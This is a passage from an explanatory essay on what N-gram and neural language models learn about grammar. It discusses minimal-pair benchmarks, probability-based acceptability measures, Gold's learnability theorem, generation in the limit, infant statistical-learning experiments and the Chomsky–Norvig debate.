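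The ties make some of these scores look worse than guessing. If a coin toss settled each tie, the wagon questions would score 60 percent, modestly above chance, and the other four new tests would score between 39 and 49 percent. The Dutch corpus had 21,557 utterances, about twice as many as the English one, and the children were somewhat older, so a smaller sample of speech does not explain the poor Dutch result.

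These results weaken the claim that the model had learned the rule, but they don't show that children need inborn grammar. Kam and colleagues say that a richer corpus or a stronger statistical learner might succeed where bigrams fail. In follow-up work, Kam found only modest improvements from larger samples of speech addressed to older children.

More powerful models don't automatically solve the problem either. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) lists results for two neural networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained in 2023, a transformer and a recurrent network. When the networks had to turn statements into questions, the transformer followed the rule based on clause structure in 26 percent of cases and the recurrent network in 15 percent.

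### When people meet unseen pairs

People can recognise a pattern even when it is made of pairs they haven't seen before. Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) showed this in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited* with an artificial language of 12 consonants. The letters stood for adjectives (C, Q, M), nouns (P, X, S), verbs (W, Z, K) and adverbs (H, T, L). Every grammatical string had one of each, in that order, which allows 81 strings.

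The researchers withheld the letter pairs CP, PW and WH, which left exactly 60 strings for training. At Cornell University, 49 students saw each of these strings twice and typed them from memory. Nobody told them there was a grammar. Afterwards they judged whether new strings were similar to the earlier ones. The string CPWH was the counterpart of Chomsky's sentence, because all three of its letter pairs were new.

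| Test strings | Judged similar, % |
|---|---|
| Grammatical, one new pair | 72.2 |
| Grammatical, two new pairs | 64.9 |
| Grammatical, three new pairs (CPWH) | 59.2 |
| Ungrammatical, two letters swapped | 28.8 |
| Ungrammatical, all letters moved | 27.9 |

Overall, the students were right about 70 percent of the time. The steady fall in the top three rows suggests that familiar pairs influenced their judgments. But they still accepted CPWH about twice as often as the ungrammatical strings, so they must have relied on something else too.

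Reali and colleagues considered that the students might have learned an abstract rule or might have used statistics richer than pair counts. To show that the second explanation was possible, they trained a simple recurrent network, without word-class labels, on 500 sentences of a similar, slightly larger language. Its average error was 0.75 on a grammatical sentence with only new pairs, 0.82 with two words swapped and 0.95 with the word order reversed.

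The result with people may have a simpler explanation, however. Each letter always appeared in the same position, so someone who had noticed only that C comes first and H comes last would accept CPWH. Even a smoothed bigram model could use part of this information if it had start and end marks. In training, strings often began with C and ended with H, and eight of the nine ungrammatical test strings lack at least one of these features. The ninth, CWPH, has both, and the model would give it the same probability as CPWH. The students clearly used more than the letter pairs inside the strings, but the test can't show that they had formed classes like "noun" and "verb".

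### Scores on minimal pairs

Researchers now test models on thousands of minimal pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one small respect, and only one is grammatical. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) used templates to generate 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

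The N-gram model was a 5-gram built from 3.1 billion tokens of news text. The table compares it with GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, and with the average person.

| Contrast | 5-gram, % | GPT-2, % | One person, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 70.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
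| Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| All 67 sets | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

The 5-gram model often fails even when all the relevant words fit in its window. "Many girls insulted themselves" is only four words long, yet the model did no better than chance on such sentences. Its accuracy was also 35 points lower on average for pairs like "that nice man" and "that nice men" than for pairs like "that man" and "that men". Both versions fit in the window, but a corpus is much less likely to contain the three-word phrase. When the phrase is missing, the model falls back on shorter contexts that no longer include "that".

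Falling back to shorter N-grams can also produce systematic errors. In "The sisters of Cheryl bake", the subject and verb fit within five words, but the word before the verb is a singular name. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, report that the 5-gram model scores far below chance on pairs with such a distracting noun. When the subject and verb are adjacent, it scores only slightly below the neural models.

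Neural models have improved since then. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested models on words such as "anymore" and "yet", which English allows mainly after a negation or in a question. "Have you sent this to congress yet?" is fine, but "You have sent this to congress yet" is not. On 212 English sentence pairs, a 5-gram model scored 62.3 percent, while 12 multilingual neural models averaged 98.5 percent. The test covers 33 languages, and the 5-gram scores vary widely. For example, they were 52.8 percent in Czech and 89.5 percent in Finnish.

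Scores are lower on a new version of the broader English test. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) keeps the 67 types of contrast but uses new sentences with either common or rare words. With common words, open neural models including Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 scored between 76 and 79 percent. Very rare words made the sentences much less probable but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. Accuracy fell more on contrasts that depend on how a particular word is used, such as whether a verb takes an object.

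Passing such a test doesn't prove that a model has learned grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote simple rules that refer only to the order or presence of certain words, and these scored 84 percent on Warstadt and colleagues' pairs. On Zorro, a similar test with a child's vocabulary, the rules scored 94 percent. Always picking the sentence whose third-last word was "the" gave the right answer for every pair in one Zorro set. Such rules can work because the sentences in each set are built from templates and have nearly the same structure.

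The researchers also built two 5-gram models from speech to children, one using words and the other using labels such as "noun" and "verb". They compared these with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same speech. BabyBERTa averaged 79 percent on Zorro and the word model averaged 63 percent, but at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 sets. Some contrasts are easy to get right from neighbouring words, so a good score means little without an N-gram score to compare it with.

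### Can probability stand in for grammaticality?

A minimal pair only tests whether the model scores the better sentence higher. English speakers can also judge whether a single sentence is acceptable. Raw probability is a poor substitute for that judgement. The bigram table from the three-sentence corpus gives the fragment "the cat" a probability of 0.2 and "the dog chased the cat" only 0.04, because the fragment is shorter.

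Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin argued in a series of papers from 2014 to 2017 that probability could do better if it were corrected for sentence length and word frequency. People's judgements of sentences come in degrees, which traditional grammars don't predict because they only sort strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. A language model's scores are also graded. If the corrected scores match people's judgements, the knowledge behind those judgements may itself be probabilistic.

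One of the corrections they used is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P₁(sentence)) / length

P₁ is the probability under a unigram model, so SLOR measures how much the context helps, per word. With base-2 logarithms and the end mark included in the length, "the cat" scores 1.59 bits and "the dog chased the cat" scores 1.85, so the full sentence now scores higher. But the correction doesn't always work. The fragment "the bird" scores 1.92, because "bird" is a rare word that the table predicts fairly well after "the".

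To test the idea, Lau, Clark and Lappin took 500 sentences from the British National Corpus and used Google Translate to translate them into Chinese, Japanese, Norwegian or Spanish and back into English. This added 2,000 sentences with various errors to the originals. They asked people to rate the sentences and compared the ratings with the scores of several models. The correlation was 0.41 for a trigram model and 0.53 for a recurrent network, so the models accounted for about 17 and 28 percent of the variation in the ratings.

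Sprouse and colleagues objected to both the test sentences and the measure of success. Translation errors may not involve any of the contrasts that linguists use to decide between theories. Many linguists also think that degrees of acceptability come from factors outside the grammar, such as how hard a sentence is to process or how plausible its meaning is. Deeply nested sentences are the standard example, because people reject them even though most grammars allow them.

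They therefore tested the models on examples from the linguistics journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*, with eight versions of each type of sentence. These are the results for the better of two slightly different trigram models.

| Measure | Journal examples | Textbook examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in ratings that SLOR explains | 15% | 28% |
| The same, with SLOR reduced to two categories | 18% | 29% |
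| Variation that linguists' own two categories explain | 61% | 75% |
| Contrasts that the trigram model gets backwards | 23% | 15% |

The gap between the second and third rows is the main evidence against replacing grammar with probability, but it probably overstates the case. For the journal examples, the linguists' categories are the marks that authors gave their own sentences, so the comparison is close to predicting judgements from other judgements. Sprouse and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the figure as an upper limit. No single grammar exists that could have calculated those marks, whereas the trigram model computed its scores from a corpus.

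The trigram model in the last row ordered 77 and 85 percent of the contrasts correctly, which is better than the 5-gram model's 61 percent on the template test might suggest. Averaging over eight versions of each sentence evens out some of the effects of individual words, which can be large. When Vázquez Martínez and colleagues used much the same examples, human ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average between versions with the same structure. A trigram model's SLOR scores varied by 0.60, but its uncorrected scores varied by only 0.33.

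Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer an explanation of why comparing sentences within pairs works better than judging single sentences. In their account, a string's probability depends on how likely people are to want to express its message and on whether they express it without error. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge" because people talk about one moon far more often than about several. A good minimal pair keeps the message nearly constant, so most of the difference in probability is due to grammar.

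By the same reasoning, no cut-off on raw probability should be able to separate all the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so at most 1,000 strings can have a probability of one in a thousand or more, at most a million can have one in a million or more, and so on. If a language has infinitely many sentences, any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero is more probable than all but a finite number of the grammatical sentences. Smoothing makes this worse because it gives ungrammatical strings some probability.

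Corrections for length and word frequency help only a little. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 on five collections of English sentences. The models ranked about 80 percent of minimal pairs correctly. But when the researchers mixed all the sentences together, even with the best correction the models ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one no more than 75 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent.

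Chomsky had similarly predicted in 1957 that if we ranked strings of the same length by how closely they approximate English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. Unlike the argument from "colorless green ideas", this prediction doesn't depend on unseen sequences having a probability of zero, so smoothing doesn't answer it.

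## By which definitions of learning does an N-gram model learn?

An N-gram model gets some of English grammar right and much of it wrong. Whether it has learned anything from its corpus depends partly on the definition of "learn", which differs considerably among statisticians, computer scientists, psychologists and linguists. The model fully meets some of these definitions but can't meet others, however large its corpus.

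### Getting the frequencies right

In statistics, a method learns a quantity if its estimates approach the true value as the data grow. If a random source writes text without end, its frequencies can be learned when the source is stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if the probability of a word sequence is the same everywhere in the text. It is ergodic if any long enough text it writes shows the same frequencies as any other. A source that tosses a coin once and then writes only Russian or only English is stationary but not ergodic, because each text would contain only one of the languages.

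Under these conditions, a theorem of probability theory guarantees that the relative-frequency estimate converges as the text grows:

count(context word) / count(context) → P(word | context)

Add-one smoothing doesn't prevent convergence, because the added counts stay the same while the real ones grow. But convergence can be very slow. Suppose a context occurs once in a million words and a certain word follows it half the time. Getting the standard error of that one probability down to 0.01 takes 2,500 occurrences of the context, or about 2.5 billion words of text.

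Even when every number in the table is exact, the model may differ from the source. Take a source that writes only two sentences, each half the time:

- I never fiddle.
- She never fiddles.

If a source produces only "I never fiddle" and "She never fiddles", equally often, then each verb form follows "never" half the time. A bigram table converges on these values as its training text grows, and half the sentences it then generates are "I never fiddles" or "She never fiddle". It gives each real sentence a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, so encoding a sentence takes one extra bit, and more text doesn't reduce this. A trigram table recovers the source completely, because "I never" leads only to "fiddle" and "She never" only to "fiddles".

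In general, an N-gram model recovers a source only if each word in the source depends on no more than the previous N−1 words. For any other stationary, ergodic source, the counts converge on the best N-gram approximation. A larger N improves the approximation, since Shannon's F_N falls towards the entropy of the source as N grows, but in the measurements on English books, extra context kept helping at every length tested. Real texts also aren't quite stationary, as the changes within *Eugene Onegin* showed. An N-gram model therefore learns the N-gram frequencies of a stable source, but it learns the source itself only when those frequencies fully determine it.

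### Identifying a language from examples

Mark Gold set a different standard in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), which treats a language as a set of strings, without probabilities. A learner receives sentences one at a time from an unknown language that belongs to a given family of languages. The sequence, which Gold called a text, contains only sentences of the language and includes each at least once, in any order. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. To identify the family, the learner must do this for every language in the family and every text of that language.

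Collecting N-grams is enough to identify any strictly local language if the learner knows N. The learner keeps a list of the N-grams it has seen, including those with start and end marks, and guesses the language that the list defines. Suppose the language is "ding dong" repeated one or more times, and N is 2. The sentence "ding dong" puts three pairs on the list: the start mark followed by "ding", "ding dong", and "dong" followed by the end mark. These allow only that one sentence, so the first guess is too small. The sentence "ding dong ding dong" adds the pair "dong ding", and the list now allows any number of repetitions. The guess is now correct, and no later sentence can change it.

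The same reasoning covers every strictly local language. Each N-gram that the language needs occurs in some sentence that eventually appears in the text. The number of possible N-grams is finite, so the list must stop growing. The list never allows a sentence outside the language, because each N-gram on it comes from a sentence in the language. *Learning Unions of k-Testable Languages* (Linard, de la Higuera and Vaandrager, 2018) proves that the guess is always the smallest strictly local language, for the chosen N, that contains all the sentences so far.

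Gold's standard doesn't limit how long a learner may take, and the learner can't tell when its guess has become correct. A model built from a fixed corpus is one guess in the sequence, and it is correct only if the corpus contains every permitted N-gram. Even very large English corpora lack many permitted trigrams.

### Why richer families defeat every learner

The learner also has to know N. Every finite language is strictly local for a large enough N, so if N is left open, the family of strictly local languages contains every finite language and some infinite ones. Gold proved that no learner can identify such a family from a text.

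Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the logic of the proof, which works for "ding dong" too. Let L₁ contain only "ding dong", let L₂ contain one or two repetitions of it, and so on, and let L∞ contain any number. An opponent trying to defeat the learner first presents "ding dong" over and over. If the learner never settles on L₁, the opponent continues forever, and the learner has failed on L₁. If the learner does settle on L₁, the opponent adds "ding dong ding dong" and presents sentences of L₂ until the learner settles on that, then moves to L₃, and so on. A learner that settles on each language in turn keeps changing its guess forever, so it fails to identify L∞, even though the sentences it has received make up a text for L∞.

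*Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* (Scholz, 2004) illustrates the two ways to fail with two imaginary learners. Bold Bonnie sometimes guesses an infinite language too early, and if the true language is a finite subset of it, no later sentence can prove her wrong. Cautious Connie guesses a finite language whenever one fits the sentences she has seen, so she never guesses an infinite one. Every strategy for such a family has one of these faults.

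The bigram learner avoids this problem because fixing N at 2 removes every language between L₁ and L∞ from the family. Given a text for L₂, it would guess L∞ and never correct the guess. Its success on the languages that remain is therefore partly due to the person who chose N.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. Each language in the family must have a finite set of telltale sentences, such that no smaller language in the family contains them all. For a strictly local language with a known N, any finite set of its sentences that covers all the permitted N-grams is enough. L∞ has no such set when L₁, L₂ and the others are also in the family, since any finite number of its sentences fits into one of them. The finite-state languages and the context-free languages, whose grammars can nest one clause inside another without limit, don't meet the condition either, because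 both families contain every finite language as well as infinite ones. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that such a family can become identifiable if the learner also receives strings labelled as not belonging to the language.

If a language is not strictly local, an N-gram learner settles on the smallest strictly local language that contains it. The learner then never stops accepting strings that the true language excludes, such as "I never fiddles" when N = 2.

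Combining all the N-grams in one list causes part of this trouble. Linard and colleagues also consider a learner that makes a separate list for each sentence and accepts a string if at least one list allows it. From "I never, ever, ever fiddle", it gets a list that allows any number of "ever"s before "fiddle". From the matching sentence with "she", it gets a separate list that does the same for "fiddles". This learner identifies the combined language using only pairs of words, although no single N-gram list can define that language for any N. Linard and colleagues prove that the method works for every union of strictly local languages with a known N. But it can't combine evidence from different sentences, so from the three-sentence corpus it would not learn to accept "the dog chased the bird", which an ordinary bigram list allows.

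### When the examples come at random

Gold's opponent may present sentences in any order and delay any of them for any length of time, so a sentence's absence never proves that it is outside the language. James Horning's *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969) instead assumes that a grammar with probabilities attached to its rules produces each sentence at random, independently of the others. A language with many short sentences that never appear in a long sample is then an unlikely source of that sample.

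Horning's method starts by giving each possible grammar G a probability, with simpler grammars usually getting more. It then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after seeing a sample S:

P(G | S) is proportional to P(G) × P(S | G)

One of Horning's examples uses ten strings: *b*, *bb*, *aa*, *baa*, *aba*, *baba*, *abba*, *bbaba*, *bbaa* and *aabb*. A simple grammar that generates all strings of *a*'s and *b*'s fits them, and so does a slightly longer grammar that generates only strings with an even number of *a*'s. No further string with an even number of *a*'s could rule out the first grammar, so a learner who had wrongly adopted it would be in Bonnie's position.

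Probability can separate the two grammars. At each of the 32 letters in the sample, the grammar for all strings has four equally likely options and the grammar for even strings has three. The sample is therefore (4/3)³², or about 10,000, times as probable under the grammar for even strings. Horning's starting probabilities make the grammar for all strings 256 times as probable as the other, because it is simpler. After the sample, the grammar for even strings is therefore about 10,000/256, or 39, times as probable as the grammar for all strings, and each new letter from an even string multiplies that ratio by 4/3.

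Horning applied this approach to context-free grammars and reported that the procedure eventually arrives at a correct grammar, as long as that grammar's starting probability was above zero. The result assumes that the sentences are independent, which Horning acknowledged is a strong condition, and it doesn't hold for a conversation or a novel. The procedure also has to go through a long list of grammars, so it can work in principle without being practical.

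An N-gram model also uses random samples, but Horning's result doesn't apply to it because it never compares different kinds of grammar. The ten strings include every pair of *a* and *b*, and both letters appear at the start and at the end. A bigram list built from them therefore allows every string of *a*'s and *b*'s, including those with an odd number of *a*'s. A larger N doesn't solve the problem. A long run of *b*'s is a correct string, and so is the same run with an *a* at each end. If the run has at least N−1 *b*'s, a model that allows both strings also allows one that starts like the second and ends like the first, which has only one *a*.

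### Does Gold's theorem apply to children?

Some researchers have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must have inborn knowledge of language. Children hear mostly grammatical sentences, and nobody gives them a list of ungrammatical ones. According to these researchers, the theorem implies that children could not learn a language this way if they were open to every possible language. Since children do learn to speak, the researchers conclude that something inborn must limit the languages children consider.

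Johnson objects that this argument uses "learnable" in two senses. In Gold's sense, a family of languages is learnable if some procedure eventually gets every language in it exactly right from every text, however odd the text and however long it takes. The procedure may be nothing like a child. When people say that children can learn a language, they mean that nearly all normal children in normal surroundings get close enough to it within a few years. Neither kind of learnability implies the other.

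Learning in Gold's sense is very different from a child's acquisition of a language, as adding a deadline shows. Johnson cites an estimate that a child has acquired a language after hearing about 4.28 million sentences. In Gold's setting, no learner can be sure to meet that deadline, even with only two possible languages, if the two share some sentences. The opponent can fill the first 4.28 million places with shared sentences, which gives the learner no basis for choosing between the languages. Failure in Gold's setting also doesn't show that a child would fail, because the texts on which learners fail in his proof are so artificial that no child would ever hear one. Johnson compares the theorem to Kurt Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no trouble for people who make calculators.

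*On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* goes further and calls the theorem irrelevant to how children acquire language. Johnson agrees that little of psychological interest follows from it, but corrects several of the theorem's critics. Any single language, for instance, is trivially learnable by a procedure that always guesses it, so the theorem isn't about languages being too complicated. It also covers every learning strategy, including those that rely on memory limits, a preference for simple rules, or noticing which sentences never occur.

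Scholz points out that treating every unheard sequence as ungrammatical would mislead a learner, although it seems to supply the missing ungrammatical examples. Someone who has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause shouldn't conclude that grammar forbids it. An unsmoothed N-gram table has this flaw because it assigns zero probability to every sequence missing from its training data. Horning's setting allows a more careful use of absence, because a missing sentence counts as evidence against a grammar only to the extent that the grammar made it likely.

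Scholz lists several of Gold's assumptions that could be false of children: that they learn by testing hypotheses, that they receive only a sequence of sentences, and that they end up with a grammar that generates exactly the right strings. If any one of these is false, Gold's result does not conflict with the fact that children learn to speak, and an N-gram learner's success by Gold's standard is no evidence that children learn the same way.

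Chomsky also objected that a child can't learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds. Norvig replies that nobody proposes learning them one at a time. A smoothing rule sets huge numbers of near-zero values at once, and the learner adjusts only the more probable ones from observation. This answers the point about time, but the rule has to come from somewhere, and in an N-gram model it comes from the person who builds the model.

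### Producing valid new sentences

Identification requires the learner to find the whole language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setting but set an easier goal. After each example, the learner outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a sentence of the language that hasn't yet appeared in the text. All the languages must be infinite, or the learner would run out of new sentences.

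They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable family, meaning any family whose languages can be put in a numbered list. The infinite finite-state languages form such a family, and so do the infinite context-free languages. The result doesn't depend on probabilities, and it holds even if the opponent chooses the worst possible order.

One of their examples uses whole numbers in place of sentences. Each language is a sequence of evenly spaced numbers that either starts somewhere and goes up forever or continues forever in both directions. Suppose the learner has seen 3 and 7. The spacing must divide 4, so 11, 15, 19 and so on all belong to the language, and the learner can generate correct new numbers from then on. But it can't identify the language, because the opponent can always reveal a lower number later, so the learner can never be sure whether the sequence has a lowest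 one.

The general proof deals with cases where no string is certain to be safe. The candidate languages are numbered L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and a candidate is consistent if it contains all the examples so far. A consistent candidate is "critical" if it lies wholly inside every consistent candidate earlier in the list. The learner considers one more candidate at each step and generates from the last critical one it finds.

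Suppose the true language is L₅. Any of the four earlier candidates that lacks a sentence of L₅ drops out when that sentence appears in the text. The earlier candidates that remain must contain all of L₅, so L₅ becomes critical and stays critical. Any critical candidate later in the list must lie inside L₅, so everything it contains is valid. The learner can therefore produce valid sentences without ever finding out which candidate is the true language.

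Generation is easier because a generator can still produce valid strings when its guess at the language is too small. Under Gold's standard, a learner that guesses too small a language is wrong, and one that guesses too large a language may never see a string that contradicts its guess. A generator can avoid guessing too large a language by moving to smaller and smaller ones, but its output becomes less varied. For the strings with an even number of *a*'s, a program that printed longer and longer runs of *b*'s would succeed, although it would miss nearly all of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth.

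Their algorithm keeps all the examples it has seen. In 2026, two groups studied learners with limited memory. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, found that generation is still possible for every countable family even if the learner sees only the current example and remembers no earlier ones. This holds if the text repeats each example only finitely often and the learner outputs an infinite set of strings instead of a single string. The learner must output a set because it can't know whether a particular string has appeared before.

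Limited memory reduces breadth. For families with a fixed number of languages, Kleinberg and colleagues calculated the largest share of the true language that the learner's output is guaranteed to cover again and again. Their formulas give these values for the worst family of five languages.

| What the learner remembers | Share of the language |
|---|---|
| No earlier examples | 1/6 |
| The most recent examples, however many | 1/6 |
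| One example of its own choice | at least 1/3 |
| Two examples of its own choice | at least 1/2 |
| Three examples of its own choice | all of it |

Remembering the most recent examples doesn't help, because the opponent can put long stretches of uninformative examples between the useful ones. A learner that chooses which examples to remember can keep the useful ones.

Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, measured memory in bits and limited the family to finite-state machines with at most s states. They found a learner whose memory grows only as a power of s and the number of symbols. It eventually produces a machine that accepts no wrong strings and misses only correct strings shorter than 2s − 1 symbols. Avoiding those omissions takes memory that grows exponentially with s. The machine that kept track of "I" and "she" had four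 states, or five with one for rejected strings. With s set to 5, the learner would eventually accept every correct sentence of nine or more words from that machine's language, with any number of "ever"s.

None of these guarantees carry over to an N-gram table. The window that Kleinberg and colleagues studied holds whole sentences, while the context of an N-gram model holds a few words, and the table keeps counts from its entire corpus. More importantly, the algorithms that succeed compare candidate languages and switch to a safer one when the evidence is unclear. An N-gram table can represent only languages that are strictly local for the chosen N. If the true language isn't one of them, the table eventually allows every correct string and some incorrect ones. The bigram table for the even strings allows all strings of *a*'s and *b*'s, so half of the strings of any given length are wrong,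 and more examples don't remove them.

If the true language is strictly local for the chosen N, the unsmoothed table exceeds the standard, because every string it allows is valid from the first example on. Once it allows infinitely many strings, it can keep generating new ones forever. Smoothing removes the guarantee of validity, because a model that gives every string some probability will sometimes generate an invalid one.

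### Infants and syllables

Psychologists often use a much weaker definition of learning. They test whether exposing people or animals to a pattern changes how they respond to new material. The best-known language experiment of this kind tested whether infants notice how often one syllable follows another.

*Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), by Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport, describes an experiment in which infants listened for two minutes to a synthetic voice that spoke without pauses or stress. In the main version, the voice repeated four made-up words, such as "golatu" and "daropi", in random order, but never the same word twice in a row. Within a word, each syllable had only one possible successor, which followed with a probability of 1. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so each possible next syllable had a probability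 of 1/3. Only these probabilities marked where a word began.

Afterwards the infants heard one item at a time, repeated for as long as they looked at a blinking light beside the loudspeaker. Some items were words from the stream, and others were "part-words" such as "tudaro", which joins the end of "golatu" to the beginning of "daropi". The infants had heard these syllables together too, but with a dip in probability after "tu". They listened to the part-words for 7.60 seconds on average and to the words for 6.77 seconds. Infants often attend longer to what is less familiar, so Saffran and colleagues concluded that the infants had picked out the words.

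The part-words had also occurred less often than the words, so the infants might have responded to frequency alone. Aslin, Saffran and Newport tested this in 1998 by making two of the words twice as common as the others. Part-words that spanned the two common words then occurred as often as the rarer words. Infants still distinguished these part-words from the rarer words. They seem to have been sensitive to how often one syllable follows another relative to how often the first occurs.

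This transitional probability is the relative-frequency estimate of a bigram model. A table built from the same two minutes of syllables would contain the same values, 1 within words and 1/3 between them, and a program could find the words by looking for where the probability drops. If the infants learned something by tracking these probabilities, it is hard to deny that the table has learned the same thing.

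Gary Marcus and colleagues designed a test that such a table would fail. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), each infant heard two minutes of three-syllable sentences that all followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga", "li na li") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The test sentences, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", used only new syllables, and only one of the two followed the pattern the infant had heard.

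In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants listened longer to sentences with the unfamiliar pattern. On average, the infants listened for 9.0 seconds to the unfamiliar pattern and 6.3 seconds to the familiar one. A further experiment compared ABB with AAB, so that both patterns had two identical syllables in a row, and the infants still told them apart. Marcus and colleagues took this as evidence that infants can learn abstract rules about the relations between items, whatever the items are.

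An ordinary N-gram table has no counts for "wo" or "fe". Add-one smoothing, with both syllables in its vocabulary, would give "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" the same probability, and backoff would too, because the table treats the two new syllables alike. More training sentences of the same kind wouldn't help if they also lacked the new syllables.

Despite this result, counting could still capture the pattern if a program first replaced each syllable with a label such as "new" or "same as the first". "Ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" would then become the same sequence, and a trigram table of these labels would recognise it. But a person or another learning process would have to decide to count sameness, because an N-gram model counts whatever units its builder gives it and can't find better ones.

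### Description and explanation

A linguist may accept these results and still deny that the model has learned anything interesting about language, because it doesn't explain why sentences are the way they are. Chomsky made this complaint about statistical models in general at a symposium at MIT in 2011. He said they had produced some successes and many failures, and that their supporters had a notion of success that was new in the history of science: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data."

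In a lecture the year before, Chomsky had said that nobody would study how bees communicate by collecting a huge library of videotapes of bees swarming and using statistics to predict what they would do next. Scientists instead, he said, design experiments that strip away most of the natural conditions. Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* replies that the founders of the field did collect observations on a large scale. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for this work, warned against overly elaborate apparatus, and his student Martin Lindauer made a detailed record of the 25-day life of a single bee. They collected these records to test explanations, and according to Language Log the shortage of such data held the field back.

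Norvig's reply to Chomsky in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* includes an example that separates description from explanation. When the US Supreme Court meets, every justice present shakes hands with every other. The number of handshakes depends on the number of justices, which can't exceed nine. One way to state the theory is a table:

| Justices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
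|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

Another way is a formula. Each of n justices shakes hands with n − 1 others, but this counts every handshake twice, so the number is

h = n × (n − 1) / 2

The table and the formula agree on every case that can arise. Norvig argues that they are therefore the same theory, and that a preference for the formula must rest on something else, such as the understanding it gives. He accepts that the formula has real advantages. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 handshakes, while the table would have no entry. The reasoning behind the formula also applies to other groups of people who shake hands.

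The example supports Norvig on one point, since a table can be completely accurate, and accuracy has some value even without insight. But an N-gram table of English is weaker than the handshake table, because the court has ten possible cases, whereas a language always has cases that the table lacks, and smoothing estimates those only roughly. Norvig accepts that no N-gram model can cover all of English, and says that nobody proposes one alone as a serious model of how people use language. He defends probabilistic models in general, including those with grammatical structure.

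Norvig also shows that counting can correct an explanation that people take for granted. English-speaking children learn the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a corpus of a trillion words, "ie" is almost four times as common as "ei", so the first half of the rule is right about 79 percent of the time. But "ie" is still nearly three times as common as "ei" after "c", as in "science" and "ancient", so adding "except after C" lowers the accuracy to about 75 percent. The counts show that the rule is wrong, but explaining English spelling would require facts about pronunciation and word origins.

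An N-gram table can occasionally do a little more than describe a text. Markov's table, for example, helps to explain why the number of vowels varies so little from one part of *Eugene Onegin* to another. But this is an explanation only because Markov applied a theory that the table itself doesn't contain.

A large bigram table of English has high counts for "dogs bark" and "dog barks", and for thousands of similar pairs. A linguist can work out from these pairs that verbs agree with their subjects. The model stores each pair separately, so its counts for "dogs bark" have no effect on whether it assigns a higher probability to "wombats bark" or "wombats barks".

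## Do neural language models learn more than N-gram statistics?

A neural language model can give "wombats bark" a higher probability than "wombats barks" even if its training text contains neither. Like an N-gram model, it predicts the next word, and it can train on the same corpus, so comparing the two shows what N-gram counts don't capture.

Neural models usually have a much longer context than N-gram models, but that explains only part of their advantage. GPT-2 did far better than the 5-gram model even on four-word sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves", so it must have made better use of the same few words.

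### Separate counts and shared representations

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, proposed a network that addressed this problem. They argued that N-gram models ignore similarity between words. A model that has seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should assign a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room", because most words in one sentence have a close counterpart in the other. But the two sentences share no bigrams, so seeing the first adds nothing to the bigram counts used to estimate the probability of the second.

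The network of Bengio and colleagues represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which training adjusts along with the other weights. "Dog" and "puppy" occur near many of the same words, so training pushes their vectors in similar directions, even though the training data doesn't label the words as related.

A simplified example with two numbers per word shows how this shares evidence. Let "dog" be (1, 0), "puppy" (0.9, 0.1) and "the" (0, 1). Each possible next word has two weights. Its score after a given word is that word's first number times the first weight, plus its second number times the second weight. A higher score means a higher probability. Suppose "dog barked" appears in the training text, and training adds (1, 0) to the weights of "barked". The score of "barked" then rises by 1 after "dog" and by 0.9 after "puppy", and does not change after "the". In a bigram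 table, the same sentence would change only the row for "dog".

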